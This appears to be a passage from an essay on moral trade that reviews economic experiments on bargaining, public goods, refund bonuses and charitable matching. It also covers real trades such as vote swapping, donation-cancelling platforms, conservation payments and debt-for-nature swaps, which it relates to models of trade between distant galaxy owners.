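*Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities* (Nieken and Schmitz, 2023) studies a situation very close to the problem of counterfactual trust. Player A can carry out a project that benefits player B. Half the time A also gains 6 units from it and half the time A loses 10, but only A knows which. B can offer to pay A to go ahead, but if they don't agree, A can still do the project alone. B therefore risks paying for something A would have done anyway.

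The project is always worth doing, because B gains either 14 or 24 units from it, depending on the version of the experiment. Paying A 10 units secures the project, while offering nothing gets it half the time. When B gains 14, paying leaves B with 4 and offering nothing leaves 7 on average, so B should offer nothing. When B gains 24, paying leaves 14 and offering nothing leaves 12 on average, so B should pay.

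If A would act anyway with probability p, and otherwise needs a payment of c, B should pay only if A's action is worth at least c/(1 − p) to B. Suppose Paul would need $500 a year to give up meat, and there is a 30% chance that he is about to give it up anyway. Victoria should pay him only if his abstinence is worth at least about $714 a year to her. If it is worth $600, she should not pay, even though that is more than the $500 he would need. Doubt about what the other side would have done can therefore prevent a good trade as well as reduce its value.

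In Nieken and Schmitz's experiment, 320 students each played eight rounds, with a different partner each time. In half the sessions B made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in the other half the two could chat and exchange offers for three minutes. The table shows how often A carried out the project when it was costly for A. The last column, calculated from the published frequencies, compares the total gain with what the pair would have had without bargaining, if A had done the project only when it was profitable for A.

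| B's benefit and the bargaining procedure | Project done when costly for A | Share of the possible gain from bargaining that pairs achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 14, single offer | 9% | none |
| 14, free discussion | 56% | 28% |
| 24, single offer | 51% | 49% |
| 24, free discussion | 69% | 62% |

When B's benefit was 14, in theory no procedure could get the project done more than half the time in the costly case, so the 56% is about as good as anyone could expect. The results were disappointing when B's benefit was 24, because a deal was always possible in theory. Some B players offered too little, and some A players turned down offers that would have left them slightly better off. An offer of 11 would have given A a profit of 1 and B a profit of 13, but A players rejected it 38% of the time.

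Bargaining also did some harm when A wanted to do the project anyway. When bargaining failed in those cases, between 13% and 25% of A players refused to go ahead, giving up 6 units and denying B much more. In the version with a benefit of 14 and a single offer, this cancelled out the few good deals, so the share in the table is zero.

Nieken and Schmitz found that talking helped. In the costly case, pairs were more likely to agree if A said openly that the project was costly and mentioned honesty and trust, and less likely if A raised questions of fairness. This gives some support to Ord's suggestion that people should make moral trades with friends whose honest guesses they believe, and counts against relying on anonymous offers between strangers, which did worst.

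### Joint funding without enforcement

Economists have run many small laboratory versions of the million galaxy owners' problem. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999), students in groups of four each received 20 tokens per round. They could keep their tokens or put them into a joint project, which paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token anyone put in. In the notation of the galaxy example, m is 0.4 and N is 4, so N·m is 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each member ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gives. But a member gets back only 0.4 tokens for each token they put in, so they always earn more by keeping it.

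People don't behave quite as selfishly as this suggests, at least at first. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments of this kind, in which people gave an average of 40% to 60% of their tokens in the beginning, but 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. They saw the same decline themselves. In the last of ten rounds, students who changed groups every round gave an average of 1.9 tokens out of 20, and students who stayed in the same group gave 3.2.

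They then let members punish each other. After seeing what everyone had given, a member could pay 1 token to cut another member's earnings for the round by 10%, with heavier punishments costing more. Someone who gives nothing while the other three give everything earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 for giving everything too. If each of the three pays 1 token to punish, the free-rider ends up with 30.8, less than they would have earned by contributing. But a purely selfish member wouldn't pay the token, because the benefit comes later and the groups were either changing members or about to end.

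Many people paid to punish anyway, and they punished members more heavily the further those members' contributions fell below what the others gave. In groups that stayed together, members who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the average lost about two thirds of their earnings for the round. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible. In the last round they averaged 12.3 tokens in the changing groups and 18.2 in the stable ones, where 82.5% of members gave everything they had.

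With an average contribution of 18.2 tokens, members earn about 30.9 on average, 1.5 times what they would have had without the project. This figure doesn't subtract what people spent on punishing others or lost by being punished, which is itself a kind of competitive loss. A group that needs frequent punishment may gain much less than you would expect from its contributions.

Fehr and Gächter think anger explains why people punish at their own expense and makes the threat of punishment credible. Anger could make extortion threats credible in the same way. A person who will accept a loss to hurt a free-rider may also accept one to hurt someone who refuses an unfair demand, and both sides may think the other is being unfair.

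Punishment may not work as well for the galaxy owners, for two reasons. First, nobody could leave a group in the laboratory, so the experiment didn't test Saijo and Yamato's problem of people who decline to take part. Second, punishers in the laboratory could take away any of a free-rider's earnings, including those from the joint project, whereas nobody could take away a galaxy owner's benefit from the shared good. To cancel the 0.999 that free-riding gains, the others would have to seize 99.9% of the free-rider's own galaxy, which is hardly different from a compulsory tax.

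### Paying people to sign

Refund bonuses are meant to make joint funding work without punishment. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested them on 280 students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each member knew only what the project was worth to them, which ranged from 20 to 100 and averaged 60. A group therefore valued its project at about 600, twice the cost, and every project in the experiment was worth funding. Members could see the total and add to it at any time, and they got their money back if it fell short of 300.

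Even with that guarantee, groups funded only 43.5% of the projects. When members of an unsuccessful campaign also received a bonus of 20% of what they had offered, the success rate rose to 60.5%. When the bonus applied only to offers made in the first minute, the success rate was 67.0%, although the difference between the two bonus rates of success could easily be due to chance.

The ordinary campaigns failed because people held back when they saw others holding back. In failed campaigns without a bonus, about 22% of members offered nothing, compared with 8% when there was a bonus. Cason and colleagues cite a review that classed 62% of contributors in laboratory public goods games as conditional cooperators, people who give if others do. This behaviour fits Milton Friedman's account of charity better than Forethought's contract model, in which people care only about whether their own signature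 is decisive.

Paying bonuses on all offers led people to wait, because they could still get the bonus later, and some campaigns fell just short in a last-second rush. The early bonus brought in an average of 234 of the 300 by the halfway point, compared with about 165 in the other versions. It also cost the organiser less, because fewer offers qualified for a bonus when a campaign failed. In an earlier experiment with several competing projects, Cason and Zubrickas found that refund bonuses brought substantial gains even after their cost.

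The results can be roughly converted into gain multipliers. Money that a group spends on a successful project is worth twice as much to its members, and money it gets back keeps its original value. With a success rate of 43.5%, the multiplier is therefore about 1.44, which makes up for a competitive loss of about 30%. With the early bonus, it is about 1.67, which makes up for a 40% loss. If success were certain, the multiplier would be 2, which would make up for a 50% loss.

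Cason and colleagues cite evidence that groups of 40 or 100 find joint funding about as hard as groups of ten do. Nobody has run the experiment with a million people who each value the good at a thousandth of its cost. Perhaps the most useful question for the next experiment is whether conditional cooperators would still respond to a rising total when their own part in it was invisible.

### Whether cheaper moral goods attract more money

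Forethought's argument for jointly funding moral public goods depends on people giving more when their money goes further. On a small scale, a large donor can make other people's gifts to a charity go further by matching them.

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, sent letters to over 50,000 people who had previously given to a non-profit. Some letters offered no match, and others promised that a donor would add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given. Offering a match raised the share of people who gave, and it raised the money given per letter by 19%, not counting the matching money. The $2 and $3 matches did no better than the $1 match.

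A dollar buys $2 of the charity's work with the smallest match and $4 with the largest. So the largest match halved the price of the moral good, and people spent the same amount with both, as Forethought's fixed-share model predicts.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the experiment covered price cuts of up to three quarters, while the models involve cuts by a factor of a million or more. A galaxy owner who values the shared good a thousandth as much as a private one needs a match of about 1,000 to 1 before giving becomes worthwhile, and would ignore an offer of 3 to 1 just as these donors did. The experiment does support Christiano's doubt that people weigh others' welfare against their own at a fixed rate, since people who did would respond sharply as the price crossed their threshold.

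The first dollar of matching did have an effect, but it isn't clear why. A summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes field experiments on poverty, reports that the match raised the money per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect elsewhere. The price of giving was the same in both groups of states, so price can't be the whole explanation. Donors may have taken the match as a sign that someone well informed thought the charity was good. Refund bonuses in crowdfunding can also signal that a project is worth backing, as Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) show in *Signaling Quality*.

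A donor might also suspect that the matching money would reach the charity whether they gave or not, in which case even a generous match gives them no extra reason to give. The galaxy owners' contract is different, since the others' payments depend on enough people signing. An experiment that offered donors a binding agreement with thousands of others would test the models better than a larger match from one rich donor.

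### Values that people will not trade

In every bargaining model in the earlier sections, one side can compensate the other for a concession. But some people reject compensation for giving up certain things, such as holy land. Psychologists call these sacred values.

Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues studied sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007). They asked about 600 Israeli settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students to react to hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required the person's own side to give up something that many of the participants considered sacred. Some saw only this deal, some saw it with a material benefit added, and some saw a version in which the other side made a symbolic concession over one of its own sacred values. Among people who held the issue sacred, the material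 benefit increased support for violent opposition to the deal, while the other side's symbolic concession reduced that support.

No model with ordinary preferences can produce the first result. A deal plus money should be at least as good as the same deal without it, since anyone who doesn't want the money can give it away. The payment must have changed what the deal meant, presumably from a painful sacrifice for peace into a sale. The problem extends beyond peace negotiations, because the Nash solution often relies on payments to divide the gains equally. In a dispute over something sacred, the side that benefits more may have no acceptable way to compensate the other.

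The second result is more hopeful for moral trade, because people who won't sell a principle may still accept a loss when the other side gives up something equally serious. Victoria and Paul's exchange is a trade of this kind. The result also seems to make a stronger case for Ord's idea of a currency that people could spend only on moral services than easing discomfort did. There is also a practical reason for Krauss's rule that a moral market should buy only from people who are indifferent, since offering money to people with strong convictions could make them more hostile.

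How much sacred values reduce the total gain depends on who controls what. Suppose each person owns a share of distant space, and 1 in 10 of Forethought's easygoers decides that space is sacred and refuses to sell at any price. The bodhisattvas can still buy from the rest, so their gain falls from about 5,000-fold to about 4,500-fold. If the people who refuse instead shared control with everyone else and had a veto, they could block the whole sale. Jerusalem is closer to the second case, since neither side can keep its own part and ignore what happens to the rest.

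The study measured what people said about hypothetical offers. Leaders who negotiate in private might also behave differently from the people they represent. But the participants cared deeply about the issues, which is rare in an experiment.

### From a few euros to a galaxy

The laboratory players were bargaining over very little money. In Nieken and Schmitz's experiment, 5 units were worth 1 euro, so an A player who rejected an offer of 11 gave up 20 cents to show displeasure. All A players accepted offers of 12 or more, which left them at least 40 cents better off than refusing. People may well be less willing to act on their anger when they would lose a galaxy by doing so, but the other side's gain would then be larger too, and the offer would seem more insulting.

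Players also had several attempts. When B's benefit was 24 and the two could talk freely, pairs completed the costly project 81% of the time in the last four of eight rounds, compared with 69% overall. A bargain over the whole future might happen only once, in which case beginners' behaviour is the better guide. Advisers who had studied thousands of similar negotiations could supply some of the missing experience.

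Most of these experiments don't involve moral disagreement. The students in the crowdfunding study valued a project because the experimenters promised to pay them if it went ahead. This lets researchers measure gains exactly, but it leaves out people who would feel corrupted by payment or guilty about a concession. People departed furthest from the models in the two studies that did involve real moral concerns, one on charitable giving and one on sacred values.

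Better enforcement would not have prevented the failures in Nieken and Schmitz's experiment, because the computer carried out every agreement automatically. The players already had the unbreakable contracts that Forethought expects from superintelligent AI, but A had no way to prove what the project would cost. AI would have to provide a way to prove this as well. The language-model experiments of Oesterheld and colleagues don't test whether it can, since the models only had to respond to threats whose terms they could read.

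If talks broke down as often as they do in the laboratory, it would matter a great deal for some deals and very little for others. If two equal parties with linear values could double what each has by making a perfect hybrid good, and each would keep its share if the talks failed, a 69% chance of agreement would give an expected multiplier of 1.69. That makes up for a loss of about 41%, compared with 50% if agreement were certain. For a million galaxy owners who could gain a thousandfold, the same chance gives an expected multiplier of about 690. A deal that large fails to make up for what competition destroys only if agreement is extremely unlikely, and experiments with groups of four or ten can't show whether it would be.

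## Trades that people with opposed values have already made

Outside the laboratory, people with different values have traded votes, campaign donations, forests and government debt. These trades are tiny compared with those in the models, but nobody designed them to be easy, so they show which obstacles come up in practice.

### Swapping votes

In the 2000 US presidential election, many supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, preferred the Democrat Al Gore to the Republican George W. Bush. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to whoever wins the most votes there. A vote for Nader in a closely fought state such as Florida could therefore help Bush, while a vote for Gore in a safe state such as Massachusetts made no difference. But Nader's party benefited from votes in any state, because 5% of the national total would qualify it for federal funding in future elections.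 So a Nader supporter in Florida could promise to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Massachusetts promised to vote for Nader.

Two websites offered to match such pairs in the last two weeks of the campaign. One of them, Voteswap2000, matched 5,041 people, according to Judge Fisher's later appeals court ruling in *Porter v. Bowen* (2007). The site accepted only people who said they were Nader supporters in swing states or Gore supporters in safe ones, but it couldn't check their claims. Partners couldn't check each other's votes either, because the ballot is secret. The site called the swap a friendly agreement and advised people to find a partner they already knew. Nobody knows how many pairs kept their promises.

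A Gore supporter in Massachusetts who swapped votes with a Nader supporter in Florida risked very little, because the vote they gave up would not have affected the result in Massachusetts. Their main worry was that the swap might not gain Gore a vote, since some Nader supporters in Florida would have voted for him anyway.

Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, so a few hundred swaps there could have changed the result. The Greens fell well short of 5%, since Nader and another minor candidate, Pat Buchanan, together won only 3.1% of the national vote.

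Four days after Voteswap2000 opened, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, told its owners that they were committing a crime and threatened to prosecute them. They immediately switched off the matching system, and the owners of the other site did the same when they heard.

The owners sued, and almost seven years later the appeals court ruled that Jones had violated their right to free speech. The court distinguished swapping votes from selling them because a person who swaps a vote makes no private profit and gains only a slightly better chance of the election result they want. Fisher accepted that people could lie about where they lived or how they meant to vote, or trade the same vote several times. But there was no evidence that anyone had, and the sites had warned users about the risk, so the court thought shutting down the matching completely went too far. Jones did not have to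 pay damages, because the law had been unclear in 2000. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Petition for Rehearing En Banc* reports that the full court refused to rehear the case in March 2008, with some judges dissenting.

Vote-swapping sites have reappeared in close elections since then, in Britain as well as the United States, but they have stayed small. The people who swapped votes in 2000 also had fairly similar values. They all wanted Bush to lose, and they could trade because the electoral system gave votes more weight in some places than in others.

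### Cancelling out campaign donations

People who support opposing candidates have less in common, but they can still give their money to a charity instead, as Ord's Rebecca and Christopher did. Repledge, a company founded by the law professor Eric Zolt and two colleagues, tried to make a business of arranging such deals. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) reported that Zolt compared it to a dating site for political opposites.

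Members would pledge money to a candidate and name a charity. The Federal Election Commission's *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015) gives an example in which members pledge $1,000 to one candidate and $700 to the opponent. The platform sends $1,400 to the members' charities and the remaining $300 to the first candidate, who is still $300 ahead.

Repledge had a good answer to the problem of factual trust. A payment company would put a hold on each member's credit card, and members could not withdraw their pledges. Repledge would announce the matching rule in advance and publish the totals afterwards, so anyone could check the calculation. It expected to charge a fee of about 1%.

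The law was a bigger obstacle. Repledge asked the Federal Election Commission for approval in 2012, but the proposal did not get the four votes it needed. One of the commission's draft replies, *AO 2012-08 Draft B* (2012), would have banned the scheme on the grounds that a corporation may not help people make campaign contributions. In November 2015 the commission approved the scheme for the 2016 presidential election, reasoning that a pledge is not yet a contribution and that the company would be serving the donors rather than the campaigns, much as a delivery service does. The first version of Repledge had not got past testing, and there seems to be no record that the company matched any donations in 2016 either.

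Neyman (2020), in *Getting money out of politics and into charity*, announced a similar platform, later called Pact. Candidates and their supporters spent about $7 billion on the 2016 elections, so redirecting even 0.1% would have raised $7 million for charity. But *Status update*, a 2021 post about the project, describes how hard it was to recruit donors. People had to trust the platform not to steal their money, which required well-known supporters from both parties. Democrats were much more interested than Republicans, and the team had failed to find a Republican to join it.

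Even an honest platform can give donors a reason to misrepresent themselves. Suppose Democrats are sure to pledge more than Republicans. A left-leaning person who cares mostly about charity could then pledge $100 to the Republican, knowing that the platform would match it with $100 that a Democrat had meant for the campaign and send both sums to charity. Neyman's team considered sending half of every pledge to the chosen candidate, even when the pledge was matched, but that would have left much less for charity.

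Equal cancellation may also be unfair to the side that raises less. If one candidate has $10 million and the other has $8 million, cancelling $8 million from each leaves the first with $2 million and the second with nothing. One commenter suggested splitting the remaining $2 million in the original ratio, about $1.11 million to $0.89 million, but doubted that the richer candidate's supporters would agree.

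DuelGood, a more recent non-profit, applies the same idea to opposed causes, such as abortion rights and religious conservatism, and sends the money to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones. Commenters on *Seeking feedback on charity redirecting opposing donations to GiveWell* pointed out that someone who was going to give to GiveWell anyway could donate through DuelGood and cancel an opponent's donation at no extra cost.

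How much of this cheating an honest donor should tolerate depends on how much they value GiveWell. Suppose a fraction s of partners would have given to GiveWell anyway. The donor values a dollar to GiveWell at k times a dollar to their own cause, and thinks that taking a dollar from the other side is as good as giving one to their own. Each dollar the donor puts in is lost to their own cause, but on average it takes 1 − s dollars from the other side and sends 2 − s extra dollars to GiveWell. The donor therefore gains only if k is greater than s/(2 − s). If a fifth of partners are cheating, k must be above 0.11, and if nine tenths are, above 0.82. The honest donors who care least about GiveWell leave first, which raises the share of cheats among those who remain and drives away more honest donors.

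One commenter suggested sending unmatched money to the political cause, as Repledge planned to do. This would put off people who only want to help GiveWell, but it has a loophole. Someone who already planned to give $500 to a gun-rights group and $500 to GiveWell could put $500 into the platform, see which of the two received it, and give the other $500 to the one that didn't. They would lose nothing and might cancel $500 of an opponent's money. DuelGood's founders promised to warn donors about this and accepted that the idea might not work on a large scale if enough people cheated.

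### Paying ranchers, landowners and governments

Conservationists have traded with people who don't share their values for much longer. These trades are mostly mixed, because one side wants money.

In 1987 the American charity Defenders of Wildlife began to pay ranchers in the northern Rocky Mountains for livestock that wolves had killed, hoping to reduce opposition to the wolves' return. It paid out more than $1 million before ending the scheme in 2010, when government programmes were taking over. Wildlife officials had to confirm each kill, which limited false claims but excluded animals whose remains nobody found. It is less clear whether the payments made people more tolerant of wolves. In a study published in 2003, Lisa Naughton-Treves and colleagues surveyed rural people in Wisconsin and found that those compensated for losses to wolves were no more tolerant than those who had reported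 losses and received nothing.

Paying landowners to keep their trees raises the counterfactual problem, because many would have kept them anyway. The economist Seema Jayachandran and colleagues measured this in an experiment in Uganda, published in 2017. In 60 of 121 villages, chosen at random, forest owners could receive about $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Over two years tree cover fell by 4.2% in those villages and by 9.1% in the others. The payments roughly halved the loss, but about 91% of the trees would have survived without them. At those rates, a buyer who paid for every hectare would pay for about 20 hectares to save one. Even so, the researchers estimated that the benefit from delaying carbon emissions was 2.4 times the programme's cost.

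In a debt-for-nature swap, a conservation group or foreign government helps a country reduce its debt, and the country agrees to protect part of its environment. The first was in Bolivia in 1987. The charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt for $100,000 and cancelled it, and Bolivia agreed to protect about 1.5 million hectares in and around the Beni reserve. Investors were selling the debt for about 15 cents on the dollar because they didn't expect Bolivia to repay most of it, so cancelling it saved the country much less than $650,000. Bolivia was slow to pay its share of the reserve's costs, and indigenous people who lived in the area were not party to the deal.

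Despite this start, debt swaps have grown a great deal. In 2021 Belize bought back $553 million of its debt at 55 cents on the dollar with help from The Nature Conservancy, another charity, and promised to protect up to 30% of its ocean. Debt swaps have grown partly because a loan contract gives the lender a continuing hold over the borrower, whereas Voteswap2000's users had no such hold over each other.

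### Trading votes in a legislature

Legislators routinely trade votes by supporting each other's bills. Unlike the voters who traded in 2000, they can usually see how their partners voted, and they soon meet again.

In a 1996 study, the economists Douglas Irwin and Randall Kroszner looked for such trades in the US Senate's votes on the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which taxed imports heavily. They estimated how the industries in each senator's state affected the senator's vote on each product's tariff. After allowing for this, they still found groups of senators with unrelated local interests who voted for each other's tariffs, and concluded that these coalitions had raised rates. The act raised the average duty on taxed imports from about 40% to about 47%, though the trades can't account for all of that increase.

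The senators were mostly trading votes to help local producers, so few of these deals count as moral trades. But they show that vote trading can benefit the traders while harming consumers and foreign exporters.

### A proposed deal between two grant-making teams

Charitable foundations might seem well suited to moral trade, since they have money, explicit values and staff who estimate what each grant achieves. *Modeling Moral Trade in Antibiotic Resistance and Alternative Proteins* (Rowlett, 2023) works through a hypothetical deal between two teams at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving.

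Each team has $1 million. The animal welfare team's first choice is a campaign to make the poultry company Perdue use slower-growing chickens, and it thinks a similar campaign against another company, JBS, would be 92% as good. The global health team's first choice is GiveWell's top charity. The health team sees no value in the Perdue campaign. But JBS uses antibiotics that matter in human medicine. Slower-growing chickens would need fewer of them, which would slow the spread of resistant infections, so the health team thinks the JBS campaign would be 12% as good as its first choice.

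The campaign costs $1 million. The animal team would pay up to $920,000 towards it and the health team up to $120,000, a total of $1.04 million, which leaves a surplus of $40,000 to share. Suppose the animal team pays $900,000 and the health team pays $100,000, and each spends the rest of its money on its first choice. If $1 million spent on a team's first choice is worth 10 units to it, each team ends up with 10.2 units.

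That is a gain multiplier of 1.02, which would make up for a competitive loss of about 2%. A margin this small would be easy to lose. If each team understated its valuation by three percentage points to get a better price, the valuations would total only 98% and the deal would seem not worth making. If there were more than a 1-in-6 chance that the animal team would have funded the JBS campaign anyway, the health team would do better to keep its $100,000.

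To show what it would have done without the deal, a team can point to years of consistent grants, or publish its method for comparing grants and commit to it before negotiations begin. It can also ask an outside evaluator for an estimate, as California does when it checks carbon offsets. A prediction market, where people bet on what the team would fund, might help with a very large deal, but few people would bet on a small one.

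Rowlett (2024), in *Moral Trade Proposal with 95-100% Surplus*, described a more promising deal between two real funds, one belonging to Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, and the other to Animal Charity Evaluators. Both organizations already recommend the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. If each fund moved $50,000 from its other charities to the Good Food Institute, each would lose almost nothing by its own standards and gain the effect of the other's $50,000. This would nearly double the value of the money involved. But Giving Green had given out $320,000 in its latest round, so the deal would have raised the value of that round by only about 15%.

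The overlap that makes this deal so valuable also makes it harder to trust, because a fund that thinks the Good Food Institute is as good as its other choices might have given it more money anyway. The funds' published records would help here, because Animal Charity Evaluators had divided its money in consistent proportions and Giving Green had explained its decisions in detail.

None of these deals seems to have gone ahead. Rowlett presented the Open Philanthropy deal as an illustration, and there is no public record that the two teams made it. When the second proposal came out, Giving Green had not endorsed it and Animal Charity Evaluators had not replied.

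Teams within one organisation could also gain by trading budgets over time, as *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* argues. Suppose each team gets $1 million a year, and a dollar does twice as much good for health this year as next year, while the reverse is true for animals. If the health team spends both budgets this year and the animal team spends both next year, each achieves a third more than it would have without the trade. Trust would be easier here, since the same managers control both budgets.

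### Why so few trades happen

The law has stopped or delayed some trades. Jones's letter led the vote-swapping sites to close, and campaign finance rules delayed Repledge for three years. But vote swapping remained small after the court protected it, and Repledge did not catch on after it won approval, so the law can't fully explain why these trades stayed uncommon.

Vote swappers do not seem to have had difficulty finding partners either, since Voteswap2000 matched thousands of people in four days. Negotiation costs probably matter more to foundations. A gain of $20,000 for each team might not cover the staff time needed to estimate how much a chicken campaign reduces antibiotic resistance.

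Distrust is a better explanation, especially doubt about what the other side would have done anyway. Repledge could guarantee where the money went, but neither it nor DuelGood could prove where donors would have sent it without the trade. This doubt affects even very cheap trades, because cheats have more reason to join than honest people do.

Distaste is harder to measure because people who find an offer repugnant never sign up. A commenter on *The current market price for animal welfare is zero*, a 2025 post about paying farmers to treat animals better, objected that such payments would make animal farming more profitable and imply that farmers have a right to be cruel. Many campaigners probably feel the same about anything that seems to legitimise their opponents. Sacred values would strengthen this resistance, and a higher price might only increase it.

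Small gains may be the main reason most of these trades haven't grown. Rowlett suspects that few projects look good enough under two worldviews to be worth funding jointly. The trades that have grown, such as debt swaps, usually involve one side that wants money and another that cares much more about the cause. This fits models of moral trade, in which two parties gain most when one hardly values what it gives up.

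Better technology would help most with finding partners and checking what they do. Satellites can already show whether a forest is standing, and AI could search thousands of grant budgets for overlaps at little cost. With enough data, AI might also estimate what a donor would have done without a deal, though donors who knew this could change their giving in advance to distort the estimate. Technology would help much less with distaste, and not at all with deals that are hardly worth making.

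Sometimes society has good reasons to keep a promise unverifiable. A voter who could prove how they had voted could swap votes safely, but could also sell their vote, or have to show it to a threatening employer. The secret ballot prevents this but also makes vote swaps less reliable.

### What the record leaves out

The record probably misses many small trades, because friends who make deals like Victoria and Paul's, or the one Kaufman made with a vegan friend, have no reason to report them. The record also contains almost no measurements of what both sides gained by their own values, so it is not a reliable basis for estimating a gain multiplier.

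Nearly all these trades also took place where courts and governments could enforce contracts, punish theft and prevent violence, so neither side had to worry that the other would seize everything. Repledge relied on credit card companies and a federal regulator, and the owners of Voteswap2000 could sue the official who shut them down.

Trades between sovereign states are closer to trades between rival holders of power, since no court can easily force a government to protect a forest. Norway gave more than $1 billion to the Amazon Fund, which Brazil set up in 2008, paying after Brazil had shown that deforestation was below its past average. In 2019 a new Brazilian government abolished the committees that ran the fund, and Norway stopped paying. Payments resumed in 2023, after another change of government. Norway could risk the deal because it paid only for results and could stop at any time.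 Parties who permanently divided distant galaxies between them would have no later payments to withhold.
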